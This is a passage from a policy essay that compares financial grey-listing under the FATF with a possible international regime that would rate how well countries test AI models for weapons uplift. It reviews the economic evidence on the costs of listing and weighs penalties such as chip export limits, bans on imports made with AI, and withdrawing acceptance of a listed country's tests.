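- A developer based there has released a model in the past two years that was less than a year behind the leader on a public index.
- It has a data centre that uses more than 100 megawatts for AI.

The first test would include makers of the best open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones. The second guards against a developer moving its work to a country with weaker checks. A megawatt figure is crude because chips become more efficient, so the regime would have to revise it.

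| Country | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | In | Both have leading developers and large data centres |
| Britain | In | Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company is American |
| France | Probably in | Depends on how far Mistral, its main developer, is behind the leader |
| United Arab Emirates | Probably in | Large data-centre projects, even if its own models are too far behind |
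| Kenya | Out | No developer near the frontier and little computing capacity |
| Marenia | Uncertain | Depends on its one developer |

Unlike the FATF's filter, this one does not include members automatically. If it did, Kenya would risk being listed because it had joined the network, while a similar country that stayed out would not. Countries outside the filter would still receive ratings and help, and the regime could review one of them if its circumstances changed.

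The FATF can list countries for refusing to take part, and that would be a bad rule for an AI regime to copy. China is not in the network of testing bodies, so the regime could list China on its first day without any evidence about how well China tests its models. Publishing "not assessed" beside China's name would be more accurate, at least until China had received a fair offer to join with a say in the rules.

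### Publishing grades without a list

An AI regime could also publish the five grades and keep no list, much as the World Internet Conference did with its tiers. With no threshold for listing, a government would have less reason to fight over one moderate rating, and readers could tell a country that is weak at everything from one with a single serious failure.

De Koker thinks the FATF could do without its grey list, or at least change it, because banks can already learn about a country's weaknesses from evaluation reports and the black list would remain as a threat. But in his own example, the European Commission could have reacted to South Africa's evaluation in 2021, when the country's weaknesses were greatest. The Commission put South Africa on its own high-risk list only in May 2023, three months after the FATF had grey-listed it. De Koker takes the delay as proof that such lists have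 little to do with risk. It is also fairly good evidence that governments respond to a listing when they do not respond to grades alone.

A sharp threshold for listing makes more sense when assessors can apply it consistently, and AI assessors would start with no track record. In its first round, the regime could publish grades without using them to list countries. It could list a country only if a model crossed the country's own written threshold and the responsible official did nothing by the legal deadline, or if a developer in the country released a frontier model that no government body had tested. Both conditions depend more on facts than on judgement.

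The second is necessary because a testing body can't find a model over the threshold if it doesn't test any, so the first alone would reward governments for not looking. Marenia tested its domestic developer's models before release, so it would not be listed on that ground. It could still be listed for failing to act on the open-weight model, unless the ministry's files showed that it had acted.

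During that first round, second teams could re-grade a sample of outcomes in every country. If they nearly always agreed with the original teams about coverage but often disagreed about detection, the regime could later base a listing threshold on coverage grades and keep publishing detection grades without using them for listing.

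## What listing costs a country, and what would make an AI list matter

Even a fair list of countries could change nothing if nobody outside the regime cared about it. The FATF's grey list can make it slower and more expensive to do business with a country, even though the FATF does not call for extra checks on customers from listed countries. The FATF even warns banks against cutting off whole classes of customer, according to *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, a paper from U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

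### Why banks react without being told to

Banks have to check risky customers more closely, and regulators fine banks that don't. Fines for weak money-laundering controls came to almost $2 billion in 2021, according to Julia Morse, a political scientist and former FBI analyst, in a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center. But there is no agreed way to tell which countries are risky. Morse argues that banks use the FATF's list because it is clear, credible and easy to put into a computer model. Large banks also use many other lists and buy data on individual customers, so the FATF's list is one of several influences on their decisions.

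*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, explains that on the day a country joins the list, a payment that used to go through automatically may go to a bank employee, who asks for more documents. Banks' payment software puts countries into risk categories, which many banks update only when the FATF publishes its decision.

The extra checks can cost a bank more than the business is worth. Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year by handling dollar payments for a small foreign bank, an arrangement known as correspondent banking. If listing adds $250,000 a year in checks, the New York bank will probably end the arrangement, even if it has no evidence against any customer. It would keep a partner that brought in $5 million. Listing can therefore cut a small country off from these services, while a large country only faces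 higher costs.

Some governments also refer their own firms to the FATF's lists. In its *AML-ATF Ministerial Advisory* (2026), the Government of Bermuda reminds banks, casinos, estate agents and other firms that unlisted countries may be risky too, because the FATF has not reviewed every country. In Nepal, Prabhu Bank's notice to customers, *Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Black List (High-Risk Jurisdictions) and Grey List* (2026), names 22 grey-listed jurisdictions, including Nepal.

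### How much money stays away

The most widely quoted estimate is that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. It comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund. The paper's main estimate uses quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, of which the FATF had listed 28.

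Kida and Paetzold had to separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows, such as American interest rates or a country's credit rating. They started with 2,842 possible control variables and used a statistical method called lasso to select those that best predicted capital inflows, and then those that best predicted listing. They controlled for both sets when estimating how much lower inflows were from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it.

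The estimate describes a fall in money coming in from abroad, measured as a share of quarterly GDP, not a fall in GDP itself. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, a fall of 7.6 per cent means that about $1.9 billion less arrives in each quarter around the listing. If foreigners normally put in $2.5 billion a quarter, that is about three-quarters of the inflow. Kida and Paetzold acknowledge that the estimate seems large. During the global financial crisis, only about a quarter of the developing countries in their data had a bigger quarterly fall.

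The figure also depends on the period counted. It falls to 4.8 per cent with only one quarter on either side of the listing and rises to 8.2 per cent with four. Quarters around a listing make up only about 0.7 per cent of the data, so a few unusual countries could affect the result a good deal.

Lagarda and Verastegui used a similar method on 86 countries, 45 of them listed at some point, with data up to 2024. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or about $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the example. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 per cent in the quarter when the FATF published its decision.

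Earlier studies disagree even more. The five that Kida and Paetzold review are Kudrle (2009), Farias and de Almeida (2014), Balakina and colleagues (2016), Collin and colleagues (2016) and Morse (2019).

| Study | What it measured | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
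| Morse | Bank inflows | Down 15–16% |
| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments received | Down 7–10% |
| Farias and de Almeida | Foreign direct investment in Latin America and the Caribbean | Down 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues | Cross-border bank flows of 126 countries | No consistent effect |
| Kudrle | Bank flows in 38 tax havens | Little systematic effect |

### Why the estimates differ

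Some of the disagreement comes from the units. For a country with inflows of $2.5 billion and quarterly GDP of $25 billion, a 10 per cent fall in inflows is $250 million, while a fall equal to 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP is $1.9 billion, more than seven times as much.

Banks may also react before the FATF lists a country. Monaco's regional body published its critical report 17 months before Monaco joined the grey list, which gave banks time to become cautious. Suppose inflows to a country normally run at $2.5 billion a quarter, fall to $2.2 billion after a bad report and reach $1.9 billion after listing. Comparing the quarters just before and just after listing gives a loss of $300 million, which is the amount the listing added to the report's effect. Comparing the quarter after listing with normal times gives $600 million, which is the combined effect of the report and the listing.

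Estimates of the effect of listing also depend on the comparison a study makes. Lagarda and Verastegui compare a listed country with others in the same quarter, while Kida and Paetzold compare within the same year, which makes it easier to mistake a bad quarter in world markets for an effect of listing. With their full set of controls, Lagarda and Verastegui found a fall in bank inflows of over 2 per cent of quarterly GDP, but the fall was not statistically significant when they left out economic controls such as interest rates. This could explain why some older studies found no effect, but it also means the result depends heavily on which controls a researcher picks. Morse's result has a related weakness, because gaps in the data left only ten listed countries in her sample and the effect nearly disappears when researchers include all 47.

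Weak countries may also lose investment for the same reasons that they get listed. If investors are already leaving a country because its courts are corrupt, they may keep leaving after it is listed, even if the listing had nothing to do with their decision. U4 reports that Mariani and Nel (2022) found no evidence of a fall in capital flows after the FATF listed Uganda, Ethiopia and Tunisia.

Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates are probably the best available, because they cover more recent listings and use two methods that give similar answers. They found the falls mainly in emerging and developing economies, and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital, so an average fall of 1 or 2 per cent may mean serious damage in some countries and almost none in others. Their estimates also cover only money that moves through formal channels. Some of the missing money may have moved to cash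 couriers or cryptocurrency, and some may have been dirty money that the country was better off without.

### New laws and better results

Governments respond to FATF listing by changing their laws. Morse compared how many listed and unlisted countries adopted a strong law against terrorist financing. Five years after listing, almost all listed countries had one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over a similar period. None of the listed countries had such a law in 2009, while about a fifth of those the FATF never listed already did.

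Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that listing hurts a country's banks, which then press their government to comply. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad lobbied for reform. She also found that governments acted fastest where cross-border banking mattered most, as her theory predicts.

The FATF also gives countries action plans that set out what to change, so some governments would probably have passed the laws without any pressure from banks. Governments also respond to what they believe listing costs. A finance minister who has read that it costs 7.6 per cent of GDP will want to get off the list, even if the true figure for that country is close to zero. This may be why so many governments comply although researchers disagree about how much damage listing does.

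The evidence that listing reduces crime is much weaker. In the talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing went on to have fewer and less deadly attacks. But she warned that governments worried enough to pass such a law were probably taking other steps against terrorism. She said that good data do not exist for money laundering.

Uganda's experience shows that legal reforms may not produce the intended results. It set up a financial intelligence authority, amended its laws several times and left the grey list in 2017. Its evaluation then found more serious weaknesses, and the FATF listed it again in February 2020.

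### Who pays

The people who bear the cost of listing often have no say over their country's laws. A worker abroad who sends $200 home to family may pay a few dollars more because the bank has to check the payment by hand. If the check costs $4, that is 2 per cent of the worker's transfer but only 0.002 per cent of a company's $200,000 payment.

Morse describes Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Listing is only part of the reason, and stricter capital rules and the general cost of checking customers also led banks to leave. Lagarda and Verastegui report that other researchers have linked grey-listing to cuts in development aid.

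Charities face much the same problem. A charity that pays nurses in Yemen or Syria, both on the grey list in June 2026, sends small sums to places where banks see high risk and little profit. The FATF's recent change to Recommendation 6 protects humanitarian aid from its sanctions rules, but a bank can still refuse the charity's business for commercial reasons.

After a country leaves the list, it also recovers only 40 to 70 per cent of the fall in inflows, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. A bank that has closed an account has to pay to check the customer again before reopening it, and may decide not to. The FATF cannot control how long these effects last, which is a good reason for an AI regime to choose penalties that governments can quickly undo.

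### What could carry the penalty for AI

Banks use the FATF's list because they already have to judge how risky foreign customers are, and regulators punish them for getting it wrong. Nobody has a similar reason to find out how well a country tests AI models for weapons uplift. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI systems, accepts that a certificate may achieve little if buyers don't care about it. It argues that certification elsewhere has mattered because regulation and markets gave it force.

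As of late 2026, no government or company appears to tie penalties to how well a country tests AI for weapons uplift. The closest rules restrict particular products or were adopted over national-security concerns.

| Possible penalty | Who would act | Reason to use an AI list | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Governments, above all the United States | Weak, because they make their own security judgements | American limits on advanced chips for China |
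| Cloud access | Cloud companies | None, unless a law makes them liable | No known rule; the United States proposed customer checks in 2024 |
| Market access for models | Regulators | Strong, if they rely on other countries' tests | The European Commission can withdraw a model |
| Public procurement | Ministries that buy software | Moderate, because a list is simple to apply | Australia's ban on DeepSeek's products on government devices |
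| Insurance | Insurers | Weak for biological and chemical weapons, stronger for cyber | No known rule |

Restricting access to chips would put the most pressure on listed countries, because American companies design most of the advanced ones and few countries could replace them. But the American government would have to let an international committee influence its chip export controls, one of its main tools against China, which seems unlikely. It has also struggled to keep a rule covering many countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted the world into three groups with different access to AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it.

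Cloud companies are the closest thing in AI to international banks. They rent out computers to customers in many countries and can close an account within hours. The 2024 American proposal would have made them identify foreign customers and report some large training runs, but no final rule appears to have followed. If governments fined cloud companies for serving risky customers in listed countries, they would have a reason to check the list. Like banks, they would probably also drop small customers whose business didn't cover the cost of the checks.

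A purchasing rule would be the easiest to adopt, since a government needs no treaty to decide what its own ministries buy. Its effect would be modest, because a developer with millions of private customers can do without sales to a few foreign ministries.

Insurers would have little reason to charge more in a listed country. Many policies already exclude damage from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so an insurer would pay little if a badly tested model helped someone make one. Cyber insurers do cover attacks, but a model from a listed country can help someone attack policyholders in any country.

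### Tying trade to a certificate

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that an International AI Organization certify whole jurisdictions. Certified states, rather than banks or insurers, would impose the penalty on uncertified ones. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to them.

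Enforcing both bans could be a condition of certification. Suppose France is certified and Lorvia, an invented country, is not. If France keeps buying Lorvian goods made with AI, it breaks the standard and could lose its own certificate. Members would therefore have a reason to enforce the bans, and non-members a reason to join. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in their summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, that a few major states could start the scheme and that their trade policies would draw in the rest.

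The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell from a chair whether its designer used an uncertified model, and the designer may not know which model their design software used. A ban would also be out of proportion as a penalty for poor uplift testing. Few governments would stop buying a country's cars because its testing body had run a trial with too few novices. A ban would be easier to justify for failures in the broader oversight that Trager and colleagues want to certify.

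In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, written for the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, Shankar recommends the FATF as a model but doubts that its listing can easily transfer to AI safety, because listing works by reducing the money that flows into a country. He suggests that countries where the use of advanced AI seems risky could instead lose access to AI systems or cloud computing. The G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection.

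### A listed country that imports its AI

Suppose Lorvia has no AI developer of its own. It has a 300-megawatt data centre, and its people use American models through the cloud. Its testing body has never tested anything, and the regime lists Lorvia.

Trager and colleagues' import ban would hardly affect Lorvia if it mainly exports fruit and clothing. The chip ban would matter more. The data centre could not expand or replace its chips, so it would become less useful to a developer who wanted to avoid stricter checks elsewhere.

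Shankar's alternative would hurt Lorvia at once, but mostly its students, hospitals and small firms. It could also make weapons risks worse. A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious patterns. Lorvians who lost access to such models could download an open-weight model, whose safeguards a skilled user can remove and whose use nobody monitors. The better penalty for a country like Lorvia would restrict chips for large data centres without cutting off ordinary users.

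### A listed country that makes frontier or open-weight models

If the regime listed China, a ban on chip exports would add little to existing American limits. A ban on goods made with AI could cover a large part of what Chinese factories sell, and it would hurt importing countries so much that they would probably refuse to apply it. Cutting off foreign models and cloud services would have a limited effect, because Chinese companies provide both.

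Other governments could also forbid companies from hosting a Chinese open-weight model or building products on it. The developer would lose some foreign customers, but a person who wanted help with a weapon could still run a copy at home.

Listing the United States would be harder still. It controls much of the supply of chips, and other countries depend on its models and cloud services, so a ban might hurt their economies more than the American one. In 2026, Britain's testing body had no new American models for 17 days, which showed that the United States can cut off Britain more easily than Britain can cut off the United States.

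Neither proposal therefore works well against the countries whose testing matters most. The FATF's list has the most effect on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them, but other countries need the leading AI producers more than those producers need them.

### Withdrawing trust in a country's tests

A milder penalty could still affect the leading producers. The members of an AI regime could agree to bar sales of any new closed frontier model in their markets until a government testing body has checked it for weapons uplift. Normally, they would accept tests by the developer's own government. If the regime listed that country, members would stop accepting its tests, and the developer would have to wait for a testing body elsewhere to check the model.

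If that second test took six weeks, it would use up most of the seven weeks that the typical leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. A company that lost its lead in Europe and Japan this way would have good reason to press its own government for better testing, as banks did over money laundering. The penalty would also fit the problem, because the second test would replace the ones that the listing had called into question. It could end the day the country left the list, since nobody would have to rebuild a business relationship.

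The members would first have to require government testing before sale, which none of them appears to do for weapons uplift. A developer might leave a small market rather than wait, so the rule would need the support of the European Union or several large economies. The United States could retaliate, as it could against any penalty, though a six-week delay is probably easier to accept than a trade ban.

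The delay would also give developers a reason to publish open weights, which can spread without permission. Members could reduce that incentive by applying the same rule to any company that hosts an open-weight model or sells products built on it.
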